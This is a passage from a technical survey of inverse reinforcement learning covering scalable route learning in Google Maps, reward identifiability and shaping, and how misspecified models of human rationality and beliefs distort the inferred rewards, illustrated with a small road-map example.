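Suppose also that the reward updates have low regret, which means that no fixed θ of the same maximum length would have favoured the expert by much more on average than the sequence θ_i did. If the allowance for regret after N rounds is δ_N, then for every such θ,

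θ · (μ_E − average of μ(π_i)) ≤ ε + δ_N.

As δ_N shrinks, a policy drawn at random from all the rounds therefore does nearly as well as the expert under every reward in the class. This argument supports partial solving only for imitation, because it does not show that any θ_i is close to the maximum-likelihood weights. In the faulty loop that always picked the best route, the average counts also matched the driver's while the weights cycled.

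A learner that practises only from the expert's states may never learn to recover from its own mistakes, and in the worst case the loss of return grows with T² instead of T. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix the expert's states with the task's usual starting states. They started half the practice runs from recorded expert states in simulated walking tasks, and all of them in two maze tasks. With 25 demonstrations per task, their method found strong policies much faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. It needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state.

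*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such resets are impractical on many real robots. It proposes lowering the estimated value of actions that lead away from the expert's states, so that the learner doesn't waste trials finding out that they are bad. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's stored experience, without changing the starting states. It also uses the expert's next action instead of the learner's, which may still be poor, when estimating the value of a state on a recorded path. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, these two changes considerably shortened the time to reach the expert's performance.

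### Two hundred million road segments

The Google Maps road network is large, but its transitions are known and demonstrations are plentiful. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a system with 200 million states and 110 million training routes. An average car trip covers 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still call the system the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that they know of.

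Barnes and colleagues first divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They then merged every segment that has only one exit with the segment after it, and split junctions with many exits into several smaller ones. Merging and splitting together made training 2.7 times as fast and barely changed route quality.

They also changed the starting values of the backward pass. If only the destination starts with a non-zero Z, a segment 500 steps away has no usable value until the 500th sweep. They instead started each segment's Z at the exponentiated reward of its best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. This starting value never exceeds the correct Z, because the best route is one of the paths in the sum. The change made training 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

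A further saving came from making only the next H choices soft. After that, the modelled driver follows the best route. Let μ_H(s) be the expected feature counts from s onwards under this policy. The gradient for one recorded trip is

Σ_t [f(s_t) + μ_{H−1}(s_{t+1}) − μ_H(s_t)].

At each recorded step, this compares what follows the driver's actual turn with what the model predicted before the turn. If every choice is soft, μ_H and μ_{H−1} are the same and the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the trip's feature counts minus the model's counts from the starting point, which is the original gradient. With H = 1 the method becomes the local choice model, and with H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning without the margin. In the experiments, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than the path model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may consider many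 routes for the near future and only a rough best route beyond it.

One study measured how often the route with the highest learned reward exactly matched the driver's. In nine test cities, routes chosen using a hand-tuned combination of travel time and penalties matched the driver's on 42.7 per cent of car trips.

| Reward function | Path model | H soft choices, then the best route |
|---|---|---|
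| Linear | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One parameter per connection between segments | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per connection | 50.1% | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward function, especially its separate parameters for each of the 360 million connections worldwide. The new algorithm's speed is a better reason to use it than its effect on the results, since it adds only 0.23 percentage points to the best result for cars and 0.18 points for mopeds and scooters. With 360,000 test routes, the p-values for these gains are 0.051 and 0.122, so neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level, although Barnes and colleagues call both significant.

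The worldwide car model raised exact matches from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. The often-repeated gain of 24 per cent is for mopeds and scooters in the test cities only, because the worldwide data did not include these vehicles.

Some of the learned parameters correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The hand-tuned penalties sent drivers on a long detour, while the trained model gave the gated segment a large positive adjustment. This adjustment is useful for navigation, but it could be misread as a preference for gated roads.

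Exact matches are also a poor measure of the predicted probabilities. With the path model, a reward with one parameter per connection matched more car trips than the linear reward, but its average negative log-likelihood was worse, at 26.7 compared with 4.4. This hardly matters to Google, which needs a single good route. A city that wants to forecast how traffic will divide among several routes should prefer the combined reward, which had an average of 2.9.

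In the path model, Z became infinite whenever rewards came close to zero. Barnes and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the weights with a finite Z form a convex set, so a program that has found two such weight settings can safely try any point between them. They also tested solving the forward pass as a system of linear equations, which was faster on networks of up to about 10,000 segments but gave no benefit on larger ones.

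### Learning before the demonstration arrives

Another way to avoid repeatedly solving for a policy is to learn many policies in advance. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) let an agent explore without demonstrations or rewards. The agent chooses goals among states it has rarely visited and learns a soft policy for reaching them. Later, it receives a single demonstration, infers the expert's goal, and follows the policy for that goal without further training.

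This replaces the gradient search over θ with a choice among goals. Each goal g has its own reward R_g, and Bayes' rule gives

P(g | ζ) ∝ P(g) exp(R_g(ζ) − log Z_g).

The partition function Z_g differs between goals, so the learner must include it. Suppose ten routes to work all pass the river, one of them also passes a bakery, and a driver takes that one. The driver's goal was either the river or the bakery, each equally likely beforehand and worth 2 units of reward. The recorded trip earns 2 under either goal, so comparing rewards alone cannot distinguish them. But a driver who only wanted to see the river could have taken any of the ten routes. Including Z_g therefore raises the probability that the driver wanted the bakery from 50 to 82 per cent. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which matches the expert's visits without accounting for Z_g, systematically infers the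 wrong behaviour.

Because Z_g is hard to compute, they train a network to approximate the goal probabilities directly. They report better imitation than earlier methods of this kind, on tasks with a goal and on standard control tasks. The method needs less computation because it represents what the expert wants as a single state, which greatly restricts the set of possible rewards. All ten trips on the road map end at G, so this method would probably infer that the driver wants to reach G and miss the driver's preference between X and Y.

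## Rewards that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

Only one distribution over paths has the greatest entropy for given feature counts, but many rewards can produce that distribution. The distribution is enough to predict the next trip on the same roads, but the learner needs the reward itself to find out what the driver likes or to predict trips after the roads change.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) define weak and strong identifiability in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A model is weakly identifiable if the expert's behaviour determines the total reward of every path, up to a constant shared by all paths from the same start. It is strongly identifiable if the behaviour determines the reward of every action in every state, up to one constant.

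If each action has only one possible outcome and there is a single starting state, the path model is always weakly identifiable, because log P(ζ₁) − log P(ζ₂) equals the difference in total reward between the two paths. When outcomes are random, the model can lose even this property. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent cannot influence where it goes next, so it acts as it would if all states had the same reward.

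### Potential shaping

On the road map, strong identifiability fails once each road can have its own reward. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, with zero at states where paths end. Potential shaping replaces the reward of each transition by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and others showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. The soft policy does not change either. With rewards on transitions, soft value iteration is

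Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

Suppose that shaping lowers every value by its potential, so that V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Then

Q′(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ V(s′) − γ Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in s loses the same amount, Φ(s), so log Σ_a exp(Q′(s, a)) equals V(s) − Φ(s), as assumed. The recursion has only one solution if the discount factor is below 1 or the values are computed backwards from a fixed end, so these are the shaped values. The policy is exp(Q′(s, a) − V′(s)), and Φ(s) cancels because it is subtracted from both Q and V.

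In the road map, the roads leading to X have the fitted reward of −1.10, and those leading to Y have the fitted reward of −1.79. X has a potential of 1, every other place has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting.

| Road | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to X | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| S to Y | −1.79 | −1.79 |
| Y to X | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| X to G | 0 | −1 |
| Y to G | 0 | 0 |

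A trip through X gains 1 on the way in and loses 1 on the way out, so the total reward for each of the three routes is unchanged. Both rewards reproduce the driver's shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and observing more trips to G would not distinguish the two rewards, however many were added.

Now suppose that trips end as soon as the driver reaches X or Y. The driver still receives the reward for entering X but no longer incurs the penalty for leaving it. Under the original reward, the predicted probability that the driver goes to X is 0.67, while under the shaped reward it is 0.84. The two rewards are no longer equivalent because paths can now end at X, where the potential is not zero. Changing the potential at X can give any probability between 0 and 1.

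### All the rewards that fit one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given soft policy. Their rewards f(s, a) depend on the state and action. If the policy gives every action a positive probability, then for any function v of the state there is exactly one reward that produces this policy and has v as its soft value:

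f(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The formula comes from rearranging log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting f back into the recursion, with v as the value of the next states, gives

log Σ_a exp(log π(a | s) + v(s)) = v(s),

because the action probabilities add up to 1. The recursion has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the soft value of this reward.

Two such rewards for the same policy differ by a shaping term averaged over the next state, so shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in f(s, a). Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n values free. The road map has five roads, and its policy has two independent probabilities, 0.6 at S and 0.75 at Y, which leaves three free values, the potentials of S, X and Y.

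Setting v to zero gives f = log π, a reward for doing whatever the driver already does, as in the adversarial classifier of single steps. If trips end at X or Y, this reward gives X a probability of 0.60, the same as in the driver's old habit.

The path model on the road map is a counterexample to Cao and colleagues' claim that maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a constant value function, and hence a myopic expert. A driver who looked only at the next reward would turn towards X with probability 0.67, but the path model gives 0.60 because it also counts the two ways onward from Y.

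A learner can choose among the fitting rewards by preferring simple ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards. It allows the reward to change over time, which enlarges the ambiguity, because v then has a free value for each state at each time step before the last. On the road map, sparsity alone does not single out one reward, because no reward with a single non-zero entry fits and several with two do. One has −0.69 on the road from S to Y and −1.10 on the road from Y to X, while another has −1.79 on the road from S to Y and +1.10 on the road from Y to G. Under the first, the driver dislikes the road from Y to X, while under the second, the driver likes the road from Y to the goal.

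### Which changes expose the difference

The proof for shaping holds for any transition probabilities, so shaping a reward that has an entry for every transition does no harm when those probabilities change, provided that the discount factor and the places where paths end stay the same. A new road is different because the learned reward has no entry for it. Suppose a direct road from S to G opens, and the learner gives it a reward of zero. The driver would use it on 64 per cent of trips under the original weights, but the prediction under the first of the two sparse rewards is 38 per cent. That reward corresponds to a potential of −1.10 at S, so the new road would have needed a reward of +1.10 to match, but the learner cannot determine the potential.

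There is a further ambiguity when the reward depends on the outcome of an action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that the soft policy determines such a reward only up to shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, the shortcut is clear half the time, so the driver would make the same choices whether its two outcomes had rewards of +2 and −2 or both had a reward of zero.

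Suppose the city then improves the shortcut so that it is clear 90 per cent of the time. If the rewards are a and −a, the average reward changes from zero to 0.8a.

| Reward if clear or blocked | Probability of taking the shortcut before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 or +2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever an action's transition probabilities change, its average reward in the new environment can be set to any value by choosing a reward function that still fits the old behaviour. A simulator that differs slightly from the real world at many states is therefore enough to invalidate a guarantee. They add that the result relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

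### Paths of a fixed length

A fixed number of steps can remove the ambiguity. Over T steps without discounting, shaping adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) to a path's total reward. On the road map, every trip ends at G, so shaping adds the same amount to all trips from S. But if paths can end anywhere, a potential that varies between places changes the differences in total reward between paths, and the data can rule it out.

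Kim and colleagues express this as a system of linear equations. Each row of a matrix lists how often one path uses each state-action pair, and multiplying the matrix by the unknown rewards gives the path totals. The rewards are strongly identifiable if the rank of the matrix equals the number of pairs. The road map has three paths and five roads, so its matrix has rank at most three and doesn't meet this condition.

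For deterministic environments in which every state-action pair can lead to every other, they derive a simple test. There must be some number of steps T₀ after which the agent could be at any pair, and a horizon of 2T₀ is then long enough. Such a T₀ exists exactly when the lengths of all the loops have no common divisor greater than 1. For example, a mouse in a maze meets this condition if it can stay where it is, because staying is a loop of length 1. The test takes time proportional to the number of connections.

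The result assumes that the reward does not change over time and that the learner knows what the final state is worth to the animal, which seems doubtful for a mouse. Kim and colleagues set the final state's value to zero. Cao and colleagues extend the result to stochastic environments and allow any known value. If the value is unknown, the learner can subtract Φ from it, and the full ambiguity returns. A mouse that does not know when the recording will stop presumably still cares about where it is at the last step.

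### Rewards that depend only on the state

The shaped reward on the road map depends on where each road leads. A learner that allows only one reward per state rules out most such changes. When outcomes are certain, shaping keeps a state's reward the same for every action only if all the states one step away have the same potential. S leads to X and Y, so Φ(X) = Φ(Y). Y leads to X and G, so Φ(X) = Φ(G) = 0. Only Φ(S) can still vary, and it changes only the reward of S, which every trip collects once.

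The policy then gives the weights directly. With V(G) = 0, the choice at Y gives

V(X) = log(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10,

and the choice at S gives V(X) − V(Y) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so V(Y) = −1.50. Subtracting the value of what follows each place gives

θ_X = −1.10 − 0 = −1.10 and θ_Y = −1.50 − log(1 + exp(−1.10)) = −1.79.

Cao and colleagues call two states linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. When transitions are deterministic, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. They prove the same result for stochastic transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states.

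The first condition fails for a delivery driver who alternates between depots and customers. Adding c to the reward for every depot and subtracting c/γ from the reward for every customer leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged, so the learner cannot determine which kind of place the driver prefers. The second condition fails for the shortcut, where two actions at S lead to three possible places. Even with one reward per place, the learner cannot separate the reward for the clear outcome from the reward for the blocked one.

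Fu, Luo and Levine stated a similar theorem for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018. According to Cao and colleagues, its conditions on the available actions are not precise enough. For example, if an agent has only one action, random transitions can link all the states, but its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward.

A state-only reward can also be the wrong model, and data can sometimes reveal this. For one destination in Pittsburgh, 900,000 transitions between 300,000 segments allow roughly 600,000 comparisons between exits. Each comparison gives an equation, and there are only 300,000 unknown values to satisfy them all. If a driver minds particular turns, usually no set of values satisfies every equation, and Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit in that case. The road map has two comparisons and two unknown values, so a state-only reward always fits.

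### Missing and redundant features

Suppose the driver is indifferent to X but avoids the road from Y to X because it has a toll. The true reward is the first sparse one above, with weights of 0 for X, −0.69 for Y and −1.10 for the toll. A learner without a toll feature still matches the driver's counts exactly and finds a unique solution, (−1.10, −1.79), but this solution wrongly puts the toll's penalty on X.

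Adding the missing feature does not solve the problem. On every route, visits to X plus visits to Y minus uses of the toll road equal 1. The learner can therefore raise both place weights by any amount and lower the toll weight by the same amount without changing any prediction. With a very light l2 penalty, it would choose about −0.14 for X, −0.83 for Y and −0.96 for the toll, because these have the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit. They are closer to the true weights than before, but only because the true weights happen to be small.

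*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that what a learner can identify depends on the span of the feature differences between feasible paths. It illustrates this with two grid worlds that have the same features but different layouts. A reward learned from one layout works in both, but data from the other leave an ambiguity that can cause failure in the first.

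On the road map with the road from Y to X closed, the trips determined only the difference between the weights of X and Y, which was 0.69. If the road reopens, weights of (0, −0.69) predict that 25 per cent of trips will use it, while weights of (−1.10, −1.79) predict 10 per cent. Weights learned from trips on the open map would also have predicted trips on the closed one.

Redundant features cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If every street has the same speed limit and a kilometre takes two minutes, a cost of 1 per kilometre and a cost of 0.5 per minute fit the demonstrations equally well. Then a fast road opens that covers 10 kilometres in 5 minutes, as an alternative to an old road that covers 4 kilometres in 8 minutes. Drivers would take the new road on about 0.2 per cent of trips under the distance cost and 82 per cent under the time cost.

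### Places the expert rarely visits

Unlike with shaping, more data eventually help with rare states, but perhaps slowly. Suppose a trip passes a certain place at most once, with probability p, and the learner already knows all the other rewards. The curvature of the average log-likelihood with respect to that place's reward is p(1 − p), so after m trips the standard error is about 1/√(m p(1 − p)). With 1,000 trips, this is 0.06 for a place that half of all trips pass and 0.32 for a place that one trip in a hundred passes. For one trip in ten thousand it is 3.2, and most sets of 1,000 trips would contain no visit at all.

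*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses this curvature to describe both problems. Changes to the reward along a direction of low curvature hardly affect the policy, so the learner needs many demonstrations to detect them. Shaping and changes at unreachable states lie along directions of zero curvature, and no number of demonstrations from that environment can detect them. Sampling noise can still push the estimate along these directions, so Villin and colleagues project that noise out of the expert's average feature counts before fitting.

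A rare state matters if the new environment sends the agent there often. Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare behaviours can settle such cases, though this takes them more mental effort. Data from other agents can also help. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rewards of many agents in the same environment are combinations of a few shared patterns. One agent then need not visit every state as long as others do. If drivers' preferences do not have this structure, a learner would fill gaps in one driver's data with other people's preferences.

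New demonstrators can also narrow the set of candidate rewards without a probability model of their choices. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best return by at most a declared amount. They prove that the set shrinks if a new demonstrator spends enough time on unseen state-action pairs and has a small enough declared shortfall. A constant reward always stays in the set.

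### Why imitation can tolerate the ambiguity

All the rewards that fit the demonstrations have the same soft policy, so they are equally good for reproducing the expert in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity is usually harmless even for a robot that drops the randomness and follows the best policy under the learned reward, since shaping and redistribution preserve that policy too. Someone building a planner for fixed roads therefore has good reason not to worry about identification, but an economist who wants to know how drivers would respond to a new toll still has to.

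The defence also assumes that the expert discounts later rewards by a constant factor per step. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so the same delay matters more to them when it is near than when it is far off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that demonstrations from such agents generally do not contain enough information to identify the best policy under their true reward.

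### Learning from several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the same expert under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, can determine f(s, a) up to a constant. Let v and ṽ be the unknown soft values in the two settings, and mark the second setting's other quantities with a tilde as well. Each policy gives a formula for the same reward, and subtracting one from the other leaves

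log(π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′) − v(s) + ṽ(s).

The left-hand side is known, so n states and k actions give nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. The environments are different enough if these equations determine v or ṽ up to a constant, and the earlier formula then gives the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping, where identification fails if non-trivial shaping in each environment can turn the true reward into the same false one.

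On the road map, two discount factors are enough to determine all five road rewards, except for an equal amount added to both roads out of S. Suppose the first driver does not discount and a second driver with the same reward has γ = 0.9. When the second driver enters X, the later penalty of 1 for leaving it counts as only 0.9. The shaped reward therefore gives a slightly higher probability of turning towards X at S, 0.625 compared with 0.607 under the original reward.

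The learner would need nearly 3,000 trips to separate these predictions by two standard errors using the turns at S. If trips end at X or Y, the predictions are 0.67 and 0.84, which are far enough apart that about 25 trips are enough. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that even when the equations have a unique solution, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant.

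Even a unique solution can be wrong when the learner does not know the experts' discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that, in a toy environment with two experts, every pair of assumed discount factors had a reward, unique up to a constant, that reproduced both policies. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full sets of experts in the paper's test environments, only the true discount factors fitted.

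A learner that can choose the environments in which it observes the agent may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates superficial differences in how a reward is written from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. If the learner can choose any environment, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. Few real learners have that freedom, and the paper also considers learners with a restricted choice.

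Villin and colleagues start from a fixed list of environments, such as a robotics laboratory that can easily change the friction or mass of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their learner first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment whose policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations determined least well. After n rounds, the upper bound on the loss of return in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, some error can remain no matter how many rounds follow.

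In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes a linear reward in known features and an expert who follows the soft policy with a known degree of randomness. If the expert departs from that policy, the bound grows in proportion to the expert's loss of return.

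## Experts who do not behave as the model assumes

Even the remedies that use several environments mostly assume that the expert follows the soft policy. This means that the expert has one fixed reward, knows the true transition probabilities, plans over the whole horizon, and makes mistakes with a probability that falls exponentially as the lost reward grows. People violate all of these assumptions, and the learner can account for the violations only by adjusting the reward.

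Suppose a driver doesn't care about X or Y, but takes S-X-G out of habit on 60 per cent of trips and picks one of the three routes at random on the rest. The route shares are then 73, 13 and 13 per cent. The path model fits them exactly with weights of 0 for X and −1.70 for Y, so the habit looks like a strong dislike of Y. We can't detect this error from the route shares, because two weights can reproduce any positive shares of three routes.

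A map with more routes can reveal the problem. With the direct road open, the path model requires

P(S-X-G) P(S-Y-G) = P(S-Y-X-G) P(S-G),

because both products equal exp(θ_X + θ_Y) / Z². If the driver keeps the habit and spreads the other trips evenly over the four routes, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.01, so no weights fit. The feature counts still match, as they always do after training. A learner therefore has to compare the predicted and recorded shares of whole routes to notice anything.

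### How careful the expert is

An inverse temperature β describes how closely an expert's choices follow the reward:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(β θ · f(ζ)).

At β = 0 every route is equally likely, and when β is large the expert almost always takes the best one. The method has no separate β, so it returns β times the true weights. The fitted weights of (−1.10, −1.79) could belong to a careful driver with weights of (−0.55, −0.90) and β = 2, or to a careless one with (−2.20, −3.58) and β = 1/2. More trips would not tell them apart, because both drivers take each route with the same probability.

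This ambiguity is harmless for planning. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner using the causal-entropy model can assume the wrong entropy weight 1/β and still recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the result and notes that it holds however the error in the weight depends on the reward.

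The scale of the weights matters when comparing people, because larger weights can mean either stronger preferences or fewer mistakes. Ratios of weights avoid this ambiguity. If the model also includes a toll with a weight of −0.5 per pound, avoiding Y is worth £3.58 to the driver of the ten trips, whatever β is.

### Preferences and planning

The same formula allows a negative β. A driver with weights of (+1.10, +1.79) and β = −1 likes both places, especially Y, but systematically favours the worse routes. This driver's shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, as in the ten trips. Opening a new road would not distinguish the two explanations either. If the direct road has a reward of zero, both predict that the driver will use it on 64 per cent of trips.

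Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this example in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner observes only the policy p(R). For every reward, some planner produces the observed policy, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward. Every pair (p, R) also has an opposite, with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The two signs cancel, so the pair and its opposite produce the same behaviour in every environment.

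Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could. The helper cannot exclude this reward, because behaviour does not rule out any reward.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. For a driver who always takes S-X-G, these pairs all fit:

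| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Drives S-X-G whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action the driver takes, 0 for the rest |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every action the driver takes, 0 for the rest |

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the driver's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are almost as simple as possible. A realistic account of a person's preferences would also have to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price they will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such an account is probably more complex than the pairs in the table. The argument about opposite pairs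 does not depend on this conjecture, because reversing two signs hardly changes the length of a program.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and in some artificial language the correct pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also consider counting running time as well as length, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but neither change removes the problem.

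A more practical reply is to assume that β is positive, so that people tend to do what they prefer. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning already does this by fixing β at 1. Few people would object to the assumption for a commuter, and it rules out the driver who likes Y and avoids it. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption, because it comes from a view of what counts as sensible behaviour rather than from the data. They don't oppose such assumptions, and they think people share them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But they think fixing β at 1 assumes too much, because it treats every mistake as random.

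They look for something weaker and mention one promising method, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They are less hopeful about explaining biases as the best use of limited thinking time, because this seems extremely hard in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

One could also examine how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls rather than folds against Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it estimates the chance of winning from the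 cards or from Bob's behaviour. Doing the same with a brain would require knowing what its internal signals represent.

### Systematic mistakes

With β fixed at a positive value, the recovered reward can still have the wrong sign. Suppose Y is worth +0.2 to a driver and X is worth nothing. The driver judges each turn by the best route beyond it and follows the local choice model. At S this driver turns towards Y on 55 per cent of trips, and at Y takes each road equally often, so the route shares are 45, 27.5 and 27.5 per cent. The path model fits these shares with a weight of −0.49 on Y, because under that model an indifferent driver would turn towards Y on two thirds of trips, which is more than 55 per cent.

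Skalse and Abate show that if the recovered reward has to rank every policy correctly, the causal-entropy model tolerates no error except a wrong entropy weight. The local choice model is equally strict by this standard. If the reward only has to give the right best policies, the local model works for any expert who, in each state, takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The causal-entropy model has no comparable guarantee, because the expert it assumes may usually take a worse action. For example, with weights of 0 for X and −0.2 for Y, the soft policy turns towards Y on 62 per cent of trips, although S-X-G is the best route.

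This is an argument for using the local model to find out which action a person thinks is best. It doesn't settle which model describes people better, and people's biases can violate the assumptions of both. Someone who repeatedly makes the same mistake is not choosing the best action most often. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues (2015) in which repeated mistakes misled a learner that assumed random errors. Evans and colleagues instead inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the preferences. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 2015 study by Hula and colleagues as evidence that noisy rationality fits several sets of human data better. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between human behaviour and behaviour simulated with the standard models.

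### False beliefs

A driver who is wrong about the roads can make sensible choices that mislead the learner. In the earlier example, a shortcut is worth +2 when clear and −2 when blocked, and each happens half the time. A driver who believes it is clear 80 per cent of the time values it at 1.2 and takes it on 77 per cent of trips. A learner that uses the true odds and knows the shortcut's rewards would infer that the main road is worth −1.2 to this driver, when it is worth 0. The learner cannot detect this mistake from the number of trips on each road. But if the driver learns from experience, they will take the shortcut less often over time, which a fixed reward cannot explain.

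Drivers may also not know every road. If the driver of the ten trips does not know the direct road, a learner that includes it among the driver's options gets the wrong sign for X, +0.85 instead of −1.10. In this case the error can be detected from the data, because the model predicts 18 per cent of trips on a road that the driver never uses. Skalse and Abate mention a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

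A small error about the environment can cause a large error in the reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In 2022 they had thought that such an error would probably have only a small effect on the resulting policies, but left the question for later work. To measure the distance between two rewards, they replace each with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, rescale both to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are opposite. If the learner's transition probabilities differ at all from the expert's, no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds for every reward.

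For example, suppose the driver gets a reward of 2 from the shortcut whether it is clear or blocked. The shortcut is clear 51 per cent of the time, but the learner assumes 50 per cent. A reward of −198 for a clear road and +202 for a blocked one also averages 2 under the learner's odds, so it reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly. Under the true odds, that reward averages −2, and a planner using it would avoid the shortcut.

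A penalty on large weights would prevent this particular error by selecting 2 for both outcomes. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. But sometimes the true stakes are high. If a clear road is worth +100 to the driver and a blocked one −100, overestimating the chance of a clear road by one percentage point raises the shortcut's apparent value by 2. Small errors about the dynamics are therefore most dangerous when an action's outcomes differ greatly in value.

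The 2024 paper also considers small errors in the observed policy, such as those from having a limited number of demonstrations. Under any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, two nearly identical policies can come from rewards with almost opposite rankings. On the road map, weights of (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) rank the routes in opposite orders, yet each route's share differs by at most half a percentage point between them. This example is less worrying than the general result sounds, because it only works for a driver who hardly cares which route to take.

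### Short horizons

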